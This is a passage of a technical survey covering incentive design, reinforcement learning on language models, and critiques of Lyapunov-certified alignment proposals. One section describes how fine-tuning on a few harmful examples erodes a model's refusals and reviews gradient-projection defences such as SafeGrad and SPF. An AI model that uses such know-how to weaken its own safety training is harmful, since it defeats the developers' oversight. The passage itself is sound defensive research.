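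### Leaving no agent worse off

A price can raise total welfare before charges and still leave every agent worse off after paying. Without a price, each agent in the two-agent example ends with 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. At p = 0.5, each has 0.125 before charges but pays 0.25, so both end with −0.125. If the planner passes each agent's payment to the other, both end with 0.125.

Economists call the requirement that nobody lose individual rationality. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, combine it with a balanced budget, so that all payments add up to zero. One of their examples has two agents with payoffs

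f₁ = −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂.

Without incentives, the agents settle at (4, 0), with payoffs of 0 and −16. The total payoff is highest at (4, 2), where the payoffs are 12 and −20. Moving there raises the total by 8, but the second agent loses 4. If the first agent pays 8 to the second, both gain 4.

In general, the planner compensates each agent for any loss and divides the rise in the total. This is possible only if the total at the new equilibrium is at least as high as before. Yan and colleagues prove that, for three or more agents, this is the only limit on the target, so the planner can choose the behaviour with the highest social welfare among those that meet this condition. With two agents, the planner has fewer ways to design the payments, which restricts the target further.

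Giving one agent's payoff more weight can leave no one better off. Suppose social welfare in this example is a weighted sum, with weight 0.25 on the first agent's payoff and 0.75 on the second's. The best permitted target is then about (1.2, 2), with payoffs of −7.3 and −8.7 before transfers. Welfare rises from −12 to −8.3 by the planner's measure, which excludes transfers. But the total payoff is still −16, so the second agent has to pay the first 7.3, and both end up with the payoffs they started with.

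The payments also include quadratic terms, which can make the equilibrium unique where a constant price can't. In the game with three equilibria, a charge per unit that rises by more than 1 for each unit of activity would be enough to leave only one.

To prove convergence, Yan and colleagues use a Lyapunov function that adds up the agents' distance from a moving target, the errors in the planner's estimates of their learning speeds, and a term that falls as the target settles. The planner therefore doesn't need to know how fast the agents learn, but it does need their payoff functions to find the target and calculate compensation. The agents are guaranteed not to lose only in the limit, so an agent that loses for a long time first might leave, which is what the requirement is meant to prevent.

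### Learning what the agents want

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, treat agents with unknown preferences. The agents share an environment, such as a polluted sea, whose state changes linearly with their actions, and their costs are quadratic. The interaction runs in seasons:

1. The planner computes the payments that would be best if the current estimate of the agents' preferences were correct, then adds a small random change.
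2. The agents play the Nash equilibrium for those payments.
3. The planner observes their actions with some noise and updates the estimate.

The random changes are necessary because steady payments can produce nearly the same behaviour every season, which reveals little about the agents' preferences. The changes also push behaviour away from the optimum, so they shrink over time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average excess social cost and the average budget imbalance both go to zero. Their proof uses no Lyapunov function and bounds only the averages, so welfare may fall from one season to the next.

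The guaranteed progress is slow. If n numbers describe the environment, the best schedule of random changes bounds the average excess cost at order H^(−1/(2n+1)) after H seasons, up to a factor that grows very slowly. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many seasons for n = 2 and about 2,000 times as many for n = 5. With monthly seasons and n = 2, the bound reached after five years would not halve until year 160. Actual performance may be much better than the bound.

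In a simulation with three countries and two bodies of water, the estimates kept improving, while those of a planner who made no random changes stalled at a much larger error. The average excess cost and the budget imbalance approached zero. The observation noise had a variance of only 0.00001, the countries played the exact equilibrium every season, and the planner knew the social cost and how pollution responds to each country's actions.

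### Agents that foresee the planner

None of these results covers agents that try to influence future prices. The countries in the pollution model plan ahead within a season but not across seasons. Jeng and Martins' "anticipatory" payoffs only extrapolate current trends.

Suppose each agent in the two-agent example knows the price rule with β = 0.2 and discounts payoffs by 10% per step. Cutting activity now lowers all later prices. Starting from p = 0, the agent's best plan is to cut activity to 0.28 at once and then raise it gradually to 0.5, while the price falls towards −0.4. Activity still reaches the optimum, because the price can settle only when x = 0.5. But (0.5 − p)² rises from 0.25 towards 0.81, so it is no longer a Lyapunov function. The planner also eventually pays each agent 0.2 per step instead of collecting 0.25. With β = 0.02 the price would settle at 0.41, so agents gain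 less from manipulating the price when it changes slowly.

### Agents that count each other's costs

Designers of robots have another option, which is to make the agents altruistic. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt a rule from evolutionary biology, by which an organism should help another if

rB ≥ C.

Here C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their genetic relatedness. For robots, r becomes the importance of the recipient's task divided by the importance of the helper's own task.

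In the pricing example, an agent that cuts its activity slightly below x lowers its own payoff by 1 − x per unit and raises the other agent's by 0.5. Under the rule, the agent keeps cutting until x = 1 − 0.5r. If both agents are equally important, r = 1 and each chooses the social optimum of 0.5 without any price.

Butler and Egerstedt apply the rule to robots that move towards waypoints and repel each other when close. Each robot's Lyapunov function is half its squared distance from its waypoint. Its cost is the rate at which it gives up progress towards the waypoint, measured by how fast this function rises. A robot may therefore let its own Lyapunov function increase if this helps a neighbour enough. Butler and Egerstedt acknowledge that cost and benefit have different units in this first version. Their general method uses collaborative control Lyapunov functions, which extend control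 Lyapunov functions to agents that affect each other's motion.

In simulation, two robots that had to swap places would normally block each other, but the rule resolved the deadlock. When one robot's task was less important, that robot backed away from its goal and took the longer detour.

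## Reinforcement learning on language models: step size, trust regions and gradient projection

A company that trains a language model controls the model's parameters directly, unlike a planner who can only set prices for other learners. But the model has billions of parameters, and nobody can calculate how welfare depends on each one. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Treated as a decision problem, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. The reward comes from a reward model, which is a network that predicts human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

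Trainers already restrict their updates, mainly to keep training from collapsing. Some of these restrictions work like a requirement that the welfare gap V fall, and others only look like one. To tell them apart, for now let welfare W be the expected total reward, ignoring the problem of over-optimised reward models.

### The trust-region bound

A trainer has data from the old policy and wants to know how good a new policy would be. The advantage of an action is how much better it does in a given state than the old policy does on average. The surrogate S(new) is the old policy's W plus the advantages of the new policy's choices in the states that the old policy visits. It's accurate for very small updates, but it doesn't account for the different states that the new policy will visit.

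Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limit the resulting error:

W(new) ≥ S(new) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage. If the right side is higher than W(old), the update must lower V. This decrease condition can be checked without knowing W*. But it doesn't require each update to remove a fixed share of the gap, so V may stop falling before it reaches zero.

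With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one at every step, its actions don't affect later states, and it currently chooses each action half the time. Its current policy has W = 0, and the best policy has W = 100. Raising the probability of the good action by x adds 200x to the surrogate, while the KL divergence is about 2x². The guaranteed gain is therefore 200x − 79,200x². This is largest at x ≈ 0.0013, so the best certified update raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.5013 and guarantees a gain of 0.13. A sharper inequality between total variation and KL divergence would halve C, but the step would still be tiny.

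Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in their theory would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate within a fixed limit on KL divergence. It also averages the divergence over visited states, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. The proof doesn't cover these changes, but TRPO tended to improve the policy steadily in their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games.

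### What PPO and GRPO keep

PPO, the standard algorithm for language models, drops the constant C but keeps the surrogate. It uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). If the action has a positive advantage, PPO stops counting further gains once the ratio passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

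This clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it doesn't enforce a limit. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token can push another token's ratio out of range. The paper's introduction calls the clipped objective a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the paper shows only that it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which may be higher than the true performance. *TROLL* (2025) enforces a limit during training by projecting each token's new distribution into a region of bounded KL divergence around the old one.

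The 2017 paper also tests a penalty of β times the average KL divergence, which is closer to the bound. PPO's surrogate is an average per step, so the theoretical β for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 is 396, while the fixed values tested ranged from 0.3 to 10. An adaptive version doubles β when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves it when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. The scores below are averages over 21 runs on seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task.

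| Restriction | Score with the best setting |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Clipping | 0.82 |

Some restriction clearly helps, even though none of these settings meets the condition for guaranteed improvement. The negative score comes from one task, where unrestricted training ended far below the random policy.

GRPO, a variant of PPO for language models, doesn't train a separate network to estimate advantages. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the differences are 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides these by the group's standard deviation to get the advantages. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO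 penalizes a correct step in a failed proof as much as the mistake. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, so it has the same gap between clipping and the bound.

Many trainers also penalise KL divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This limits drift over the run, but it also changes which policy is optimal, as entropy regularisation does. For answers that are either right or wrong, the policy with the highest penalised reward multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the optimal policy is right 2.7% of the time for β = 1 and 99.6% of the time for β = 0.1.

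### Rare tokens and long responses

The probability ratio for a single token is a poor measure of how much a language model's policy has changed. Total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1| under the old policy, so the ratio for one sampled token is a very noisy estimate of it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has changed by less than one percentage point. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although the probability has changed by 19 points.

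They tested the consequences on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100% accuracy. Training without a trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. Their method, which limits the change in probability itself, came close to 100%. They traced the collapse to the updates, at most 0.5% of the total, that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates made training stable.

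Part of the problem is that the software that generates responses and the training software that computes gradients can give slightly different probabilities for the same θ. A trust region centred on the training software's probabilities didn't prevent collapse. It had to be centred on the probabilities used to generate the responses.

The 2015 bound doesn't apply directly to this kind of training, which usually has no discounting, because C is infinite when γ = 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for responses of at most T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence is at most δ for every token, the surrogate's error is at most T(T − 1)δ. For T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, this bound is 1,677. To reduce it to 0.01, δ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

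Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, the best of which gives 4.1 in their example. They call this "non-vacuous", but it has no practical use in that example, because the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to certify an improvement, and the average reward can change by at most 0.05. This limit follows from the example's assumption that the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole responses is 0.05.

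The guarantee also requires the limit δ to hold in every context the model could reach. A low average divergence can't establish this, since a divergence of 1 in a context that occurs once in a million responses adds only a millionth to the average. Li and colleagues' method discards every sampled response in which some token exceeds δ, though they acknowledge that this tests the requirement without enforcing it. The method also discards longer responses more often. If each token had a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, the trainer would discard 4% of 400-token responses but 34% of 4,096-token ones.

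In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method kept training stable, while PPO's clipping increased the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. The theorem doesn't explain this stability, because the experiments used a threshold of δ = 0.05, for which the classical error bound at 4,096 tokens is about 840,000.

### Distance and direction

A limit on KL divergence controls how far the policy moves, but even a small update can still move it in the wrong direction. For the agent that earns 1 or −1 per step, the table compares a KL limit of 0.03, the 2015 bound with C = 39,600, and the gradient condition ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ 0. For scale, PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot had a KL divergence of about 0.02.

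| Probability of the good action | Change in W | KL divergence | KL limit | 2015 bound | Gradient condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | +20 | 0.02 | allows | doesn't certify | allows |
| 0.5 to 0.501 | +0.2 | 0.000002 | allows | certifies | allows |
| 0.5 to 0.499 | −0.2 | 0.000002 | allows | doesn't certify | forbids |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | −20 | 0.02 | allows | doesn't certify | forbids |

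The KL limit allows all four updates, and a trainer could repeat the harmful ones until the agent always chose the bad action. In TRPO and PPO, the update direction comes from the surrogate objective, so it is only as good as the reward and the estimated advantages. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the policy can get after an update with a KL limit, but the bound doesn't guarantee improvement.

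The 2015 bound guarantees improvement only when the surrogate's gain exceeds the penalty, a condition researchers sometimes overlook. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), for example, starts from the bound but concludes that raising the surrogate guarantees improvement as long as the policy's deviation stays under control.

### The gradient gap and the right step size

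An update in a good direction can still lower performance if the step is too large. Suk and Duan analyse this in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2026) for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0. For a single prompt, the welfare gap is V = 1 − J, where J is the probability of a correct response.

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction to move θ to make that response more likely. Suk and Duan average these gradients over the correct responses, subtract the average over the wrong ones, and call the result the gradient gap. The ordinary gradient of J equals J(1 − J) times the gradient gap, so it becomes small when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, even if the gap stays large.

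Suppose the trainer moves θ a distance η in direction w, and let m be the inner product of w and the gradient gap. Suk and Duan prove that

|change in ln(J/(1 − J)) − mη| ≤ Kη²,

where K = L + 8G², G is the greatest length of a log-probability gradient, and L limits how fast that gradient changes with θ. If η is at most m/(2K), and also at most 1/(2√L), the log-odds of success rise by at least mη/2. Equivalently, the odds of failure, (1 − J)/J, shrink at least by the factor e^(−mη/2). These odds are zero only when J = 1, so they are a Lyapunov function for training. If m stays above some positive level, a fixed step size removes at least a fixed share of them with every update.

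For example, let L = G = 1, so that K = 9, and suppose m is always at least 0.9. With a step of 0.05, each update then raises the log-odds by at least 0.0225, so J rises from 10% to 90% within 196 updates. If m can be as low as 0.01, the largest step the guarantee covers is about 0.0006. Suk and Duan also construct a problem with these values of L, G and m in which any step between 0.3 and 0.35 lowers J at every update until J approaches zero, although m is always positive.

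The paper describes the threshold between convergence and collapse as sharp, which is true of how it scales with m. But the two limits differ by a factor of 540, and the theorems don't cover step sizes between them. A trainer also usually can't compute L or G for a large network.

The collapse happens because the update changes the weights of wrong responses less evenly than those of correct ones. Suppose an update of length η multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^(0.1η). Wrong responses fall into two groups of equal total probability, and the update multiplies weights by e^η in one group and by e^(−η) in the other. The average log-weight of wrong responses doesn't change while that of correct ones rises, so the direction favours correct responses. With η = 0.1, the odds of success rise by 0.5%. With η = 0.5, they fall by 7%, because the wrong responses that gain weight gain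 more than the others lose.

Longer responses require smaller steps. Treating each token separately, Suk and Duan show that the largest safe step is roughly proportional to 1/T for responses of length T. GRPO shrinks the step this way by dividing each response's contribution by its length, but Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group average, does not.

The theorem's safe step is also proportional to 1 − J, where J is the success rate. GRPO's actual step is proportional to √(J(1 − J)) and Dr. GRPO's to J(1 − J). The table shows the actual step as a multiple of the safe step, for a fixed response length and a learning rate that makes the two steps equal at J = 0.5.

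| Success rate J | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Suk and Duan suggest that this overshooting may be why GRPO's success rate often plateaus below 100%. This is still a hypothesis, because their collapse theorem doesn't show that the step must shrink with 1 − J.

In a simulated problem with 100 possible answers and ten-dimensional prompts, they trained with a step size of 0.1 and followed 500 test prompts, some of which improved exponentially fast while others didn't improve at all. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with GRPO on three sets of maths problems. Accuracy rose with the accumulated alignment (the sum of mη over updates) along a curve like the one in the theory. But they estimated m from the size of GRPO's own gradient, using a formula from the theory, and ran each problem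 set once. These runs don't compare step sizes, so they don't test the threshold.

The theory also treats one prompt at a time. An update that helps with one prompt can have a negative m for another. Suk and Duan also note that a step that is safe for some prompts may be too long for others.

### Projecting gradients to protect safety

Gradient projection restricts the direction of an update. The trainer uses the earlier correction formula with α = 0 and replaces the welfare gap with a second loss.

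Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used this method to keep networks from forgetting old tasks. They stored examples from each old task and required that, to first order, no update raise the loss on any task's stored examples. With several old tasks, the closest allowed update no longer has a one-line formula, but the trainer can find it by solving a small optimization problem with one variable per old task, even if the network has a million parameters.

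The method averaged 86% accuracy on 20 tasks of recognising rotated digits, compared with 53% for ordinary training. Accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points after the network had learned the later ones. When the network made five passes through each task's data instead of one, accuracy on old tasks fell by 2 points with the method and by 40 with ordinary training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that the loss is nearly linear over one update and that the stored examples represent the old tasks well.

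Small errors in the linear prediction can add up. If the safety loss is (x² + y²)/2, a point at distance 1 from the minimum has a loss of 0.5. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient meets the constraint exactly but raises the loss by 0.005. After 1,000 such steps, the loss is 5.5.

Several groups now apply projection to fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and a company trains its language model to imitate them. A few harmful examples can make the model comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the customer's gradient with that of a safety loss, which measures how far the model's responses to 100 safety prompts have drifted from the original model's. If the two gradients conflict, it projects the customer's gradient. In either case it then adds the safety gradient, so to first order the safety loss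 must fall whenever its gradient isn't zero, which is a stricter condition than α = 0.

At the start, however, the model is identical to the original, so the safety loss and its gradient are both zero. The first update is therefore uncorrected, and the method can only pull the model back after it has drifted. Yi and colleagues also use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, which can undo the projection. For example, a projected gradient of (1, −1) is at right angles to a safety gradient of (1, 1), but if the optimiser halves the first coordinate, the model moves in the direction (−0.5, 1), which raises the safety loss.

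The method was tested on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, with 1,000 examples of classifying text as positive or negative. Between 5% and 25% of the examples were harmful. Another model then judged Gemma's responses to 1,000 dangerous prompts.

| Method | Harmful responses, average | Harmful responses, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
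| Mixing in safety examples | 22.8% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Restoring a safety prompt after training | 11.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 4.0% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss. The gradients conflicted only mildly, with a cosine of −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, projection shortens the customer's gradient by just over 1%.

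Yi and colleagues found no conflict with harmless data, where the cosine was 0.02. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that the gradients often conflict even for ordinary tasks. In their tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.5% of malicious requests before fine-tuning, 14.5% after 20 passes through a set of maths problems, and 45% after 20 passes through a set of coding problems. Small errors that accumulate may explain some of this increase, since safety can erode even when each update is almost at right angles to the safety gradient.

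The paper's remedy, SPF, removes the parts of the gradient that conflict with a few dominant safety directions. According to the paper, a single safety example is enough to estimate the main direction, and SPF restores nearly all of the original model's safety while keeping its performance on the customer's task. The theory bounds how far safety can drift, which is weaker than a proof that it never declines.

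*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, 2026) instead adjusts the restriction during training. The trainer constrains updates using an estimate of the current safety risk, which comes from either a separate judge or a predictor that reads the model's internal activations. In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this preserved safety with both harmless and harmful data. Such a method depends on detecting the risk in time.

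All of these safety losses are averages over prompts, so improvements on some prompts can offset serious failures on others. If the loss falls by 0.1 on 80 prompts and rises by 0.4 on 20, the average doesn't change. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on average degradation and still get worse on a substantial share of safety prompts. A separate constraint for each prompt, like Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's constraint for each old task, would prevent this to first order, but the trainer would have to compute a gradient for every prompt at every update.

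## Calibrated Transparency: a proposal for certified alignment training

*Calibrated Transparency*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, proposes a Lyapunov condition for a language model's entire alignment training. The proposal has five parts. A model's stated confidence must match its accuracy, a Lyapunov function must certify its updates, and its preferences may change only slightly at a time. Cryptographic proofs make the records auditable, and all of this must hold against attackers with limited computing power. The proposal is intended for models with 10 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

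The certificate is a function V of a state x that is zero only at equilibrium, inside a safe set. V must fall at a rate that depends on the distance to equilibrium. Each update takes four steps:

1. Compute V(x) and its rate of change, and stop if V(x) is above a limit V_max.
2. Propose an ordinary gradient step Δ₀ on the training loss, with step size η.
3. Correct it to Δ = Δ₀ − λ(1 − SCI)∇V(x), where SCI is a composite safety score.
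4. Accept the update if V(x + Δ) ≤ V(x) + ε. Otherwise reduce η and try again.

The post claims that these updates provably stay within the safe set. It reports no experiment with the rule and refers to a longer paper for proofs. The author plans a 90-day case study on a frontier model. The author calls the framework necessary but not sufficient, and says it does not cover superintelligent deception, unbounded self-modification or competitive races between developers. The author asks readers whether Lyapunov verification is feasible for models with billions of parameters.

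### A state plus a parameter change

The fourth step adds a parameter change Δ to a state x, which makes sense only if x is the parameter vector θ. But the framework also monitors x while the system runs, when an ordinary model's parameters don't change. Monitoring x makes sense if x is the agent's situation, but then Δ can't be added to it. For Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum, Δ would have about 1,200 entries and x would have two.

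One repair is to define V on the parameters, for example as the welfare gap. Another is to keep V as a certificate over states and define a second function, F(θ), as the worst violation of the decrease condition across all states under the policy θ. The trainer then lowers F by changing θ, much as Gursoy and Mansard trained on a certified margin. This second repair would again certify only the agent's behaviour.

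The decrease condition also needs a correction if there are several equilibria. It measures distance from a single point x_eq, so at any other equilibrium it would require V to fall below zero. It should use the distance to the nearest equilibrium instead. This matters for neural networks because many parameter vectors produce the same policy.

### A penalty in place of a projection

The composite score combines four measurements.

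| Measurement | Definition | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| HAM | rank correlation between the model's rankings and those of experts | at least 0.80 |
| CD | error in the model's stated confidence | at most 0.05 |
| DR | average KL divergence from a reference model | at most 0.20 |
| SI | exp(−\|dV/dt\|) | at least 0.90 |

SCI is the fourth root of HAM × (1 − CD) × (1 − DR) × SI. A model exactly at all four thresholds has an SCI of 0.86.

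The post calls the third step a projection, but it is a penalty, equivalent to adding a multiple of V to the training loss. Its size doesn't depend on whether the proposed update would raise V. In the earlier example, with ∇V = (3, 4) and Δ₀ = (1, −0.5), the projection subtracted 0.08∇V. At an SCI of 0.86, the penalty matches this only if λ is about 0.57. If the SCI then rises to 0.95 and λ stays the same, V is predicted to rise by about 0.29. The penalty also changes the proposal (−1, −1), which is already predicted to lower V by 7.

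When the SCI is 1, the correction is zero, so even an update that raises V goes through unchanged. A score of exactly 1 is unlikely during training, since it requires a policy identical to the reference and a V that isn't changing, but the correction already weakens at scores well below 1. Using the projection formula instead would make the correction depend on the conflict between the update and V.

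The fourth step has a related fault, because reducing η shrinks the proposal but not the correction. Suppose V = 10θ², θ = 1, λ = 1 and SCI = 0.86. Even with η = 0, the correction moves θ to −1.8 and raises V from 10 to 32.4, so no choice of η passes the test if the tolerance is small. The trainer should shrink the proposal and the correction together.

### What the tolerance allows

If ε = 0.01, V can rise by 0.01 at every update. A run that starts at V = 1 could reach a limit of 10 after 900 updates that each pass the test. Training would then stop, but the policy would have become steadily worse.

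If V is defined on the parameters and computed exactly, the rule guarantees that V never exceeds V_max + ε, because the next check stops the run. The parameters therefore stay in the safe set if that set contains every point where V is at most V_max + ε, though the same guarantee holds for a run that never improves.

The test could also require progress by accepting an update only if V(θ + Δ) ≤ (1 − α)V(θ) + ε. With α = ε = 0.01, the error floor ε/α is 1, so a run that starts at V = 1 stays at or below 1, and a run that starts at V = 10 moves down towards 1. The trainer may find no update that passes, for instance at a poor policy where the gradient is zero.

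*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a stricter test for neural controllers. After training, a solver searches for a certificate for the controller with its parameters fixed. If it finds none, training can resume with a penalty on the remaining violation. Each candidate has to pass on its own, not just in comparison with the previous one, so small increases can't accumulate. The guarantee holds whichever optimiser produced the controller. However, the penalty is only a heuristic, so retraining may never produce a controller that passes.

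### A stability index that penalises progress

The index SI = exp(−|dV/dt|) has the same value whether V rises or falls at a given rate. Requiring SI ≥ 0.90 therefore limits the rate to −ln 0.90, or about 0.105, in either direction. Starting from 10, V would take at least about 95 units of time to reach zero.

This can contradict the requirement that V fall faster when the system is further from equilibrium. Suppose V is 10 and falls by 10% of its value per unit of time. Then dV/dt = −1 and SI is 0.37. With the other three measurements at their thresholds, SCI is 0.69, which is below the framework's incident threshold of 0.70. A policy stuck at V = 10 has an SI of 1 and an SCI of 0.88.

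Whether a policy passes the threshold also depends on the units of V. Dividing V by 10 leaves the certified behaviour unchanged but raises the first policy's SI from 0.37 to 0.905, which is enough to pass.

An index that avoids both problems is

exp(−max(0, α + (dV/dt)/V)),

which equals 1 whenever V falls at least at the relative rate α. With α = 0.1, a stuck policy scores 0.905, so the threshold would have to be higher than 0.90. At 0.95, V would have to fall by about 5% per unit of time.

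### A negative probability

The framework's main theorem bounds the chance that anything fails. It adds up the probabilities εᵢ of four kinds of failure (miscalibration, a violated constraint, a successful attack and undetected deception) and subtracts

max(0, εᵢ + εⱼ − 1 + ρᵢⱼ)

for each pair, where ρᵢⱼ is an upper bound, between 0 and 1, on how strongly the two failures depend on each other.

The subtraction is a mistake. Overlap between failures can be subtracted only if it is known to be at least that large, and an upper bound on dependence can't establish this. ρᵢⱼ = 1 is always a valid upper bound, and using it for four failures with probability 5% each would give a bound of 20% minus six corrections of 10%, or −40%. Without the corrections, the bound is 20%, which holds however the failures are related.

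The proof sketch also assumes that the chance of violating a constraint shrinks exponentially with time. The update rule doesn't support this, since the fourth step accepts small increases in V indefinitely.

### The size of a certificate

Even a repaired rule needs a V that someone can construct and check. *Calibrated Transparency* proposes sum-of-squares programming for this, in which the matrix for a degree-four polynomial in n variables has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows. The matrix grows with n as follows.

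| Variables | Terms | Matrix entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 27 million |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 250 billion |
| 10 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁹ |

At eight bytes per entry, the matrix for 1,000 variables takes two terabytes. Storing just one number per term would take 400 million terabytes for the smallest model the framework covers. Sparse programs work well for chains of oscillators, but a language model's parameters interact much more densely. The model's layers also contain exponentials, so the designer would first have to approximate them with polynomials and bound the error.

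The alternative is to certify a few quantities that summarise the model. *EntroPIC* (2025) does this for the entropy of a language model's outputs, which training can reduce so far that the model stops trying new answers. A controller steers entropy towards a target by reacting to the present error e and the accumulated error I. In the linear model of this process,

V = e² + bI²/(1 − b)

falls at every step until both errors are zero, provided that 0 < b < 1 and a² < 1 − b. Here a = 1 − CK_p and b = CK_i, where K_p and K_i are the controller's two gains and C is how strongly entropy responds to it.

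With C = 1, K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.1, the condition is 0.25 < 0.9, which holds. If C is really 4, the condition becomes 1 < 0.6, which fails. The error then changes sign at every step and eventually grows by about 22% per step. So this certificate is easy to check but requires an estimate of C. It certifies only that the model's randomness stays near its target, which can happen at any level of welfare.

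In *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, Nagaraj (2026) considers several models that keep learning inside one institution and influence one another. V is half the sum of their squared weights. Each model's weights decay towards zero at rate α, and the models are coupled with strength γ. The system is stable if γ is below α/|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix of influences between models. For five models with α = 0.1, this threshold is 0.40 if the models all influence each other equally, 0.124 if they form a ring, and 0.10 if they all connect through one central model.

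The thresholds depend on a questionable sign in the coupling equation. Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards a shared target and the other models' weights, but the equation moves each model away from the others' weights. With two models, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.15, their difference grows by 5% per unit of time while their sum shrinks. If the models pulled each other closer, no coupling strength could make this system unstable.

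Nagaraj identifies a problem with monitoring V during training. In this model, once the coefficients are in the stable range, the decrease inequality holds at every set of weights, and by the widest margin when the weights are huge, so checking it at the current weights cannot show whether they have blown up. The same would be true in *Calibrated Transparency* if the trainer calculated dV/dt from an assumed model of training instead of measuring it.

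Nagaraj also warns against treating the state as a model's full set of weights. Setting all the weights to zero would destroy the model, and the noise floor of V grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For five models with α = 0.1 and a noise coefficient of 0.1, the floor without coupling is 1.25 in ten dimensions and 12.5 billion in 100 billion dimensions. The state should instead be something small, such as an adapter (a small set of added, trainable weights) or a summary statistic. Nagaraj doesn't test whether such a quantity follows the assumed equation in a real model.

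### Control theory at every layer

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues more broadly that control theory should be central to alignment research. The paper's Alignment Control Stack divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to interacting agents and society. Each layer has its own states, measurements and controls. A controller at one layer should guarantee limits that the next layer can rely on. For example, if training keeps the weights within 0.1 of a target and a safety score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the score stays within 0.5 of its value at the target.

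Perrier illustrates this with a toy model in which the weights change by wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + noise, where u is the update. A behaviour score is y = ⟨c, w⟩ + noise, where c is a known vector. The trainer minimises a quadratic penalty on the size of the updates and the distance from the target weights w*. This problem has an exact solution, and the minimum future penalty is a Lyapunov function when there is no noise.

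The printed solution mistakenly sets u in proportion to w, which drives the weights to zero. It should use w − w* instead. With one weight and equal costs, the correct rule reduces the distance to w* by 62% at each step.

A more serious problem arises when the controller has to infer the weights from the score, because from one number per step it can learn only the combination of weights that affects the score. If noise also disturbs other directions in weight space, uncertainty about them grows without limit, and the steady-state filter that Perrier uses doesn't exist. In practice, trainers know the weights exactly but don't know c, the effect of each weight on behaviour, which the toy model takes as given.

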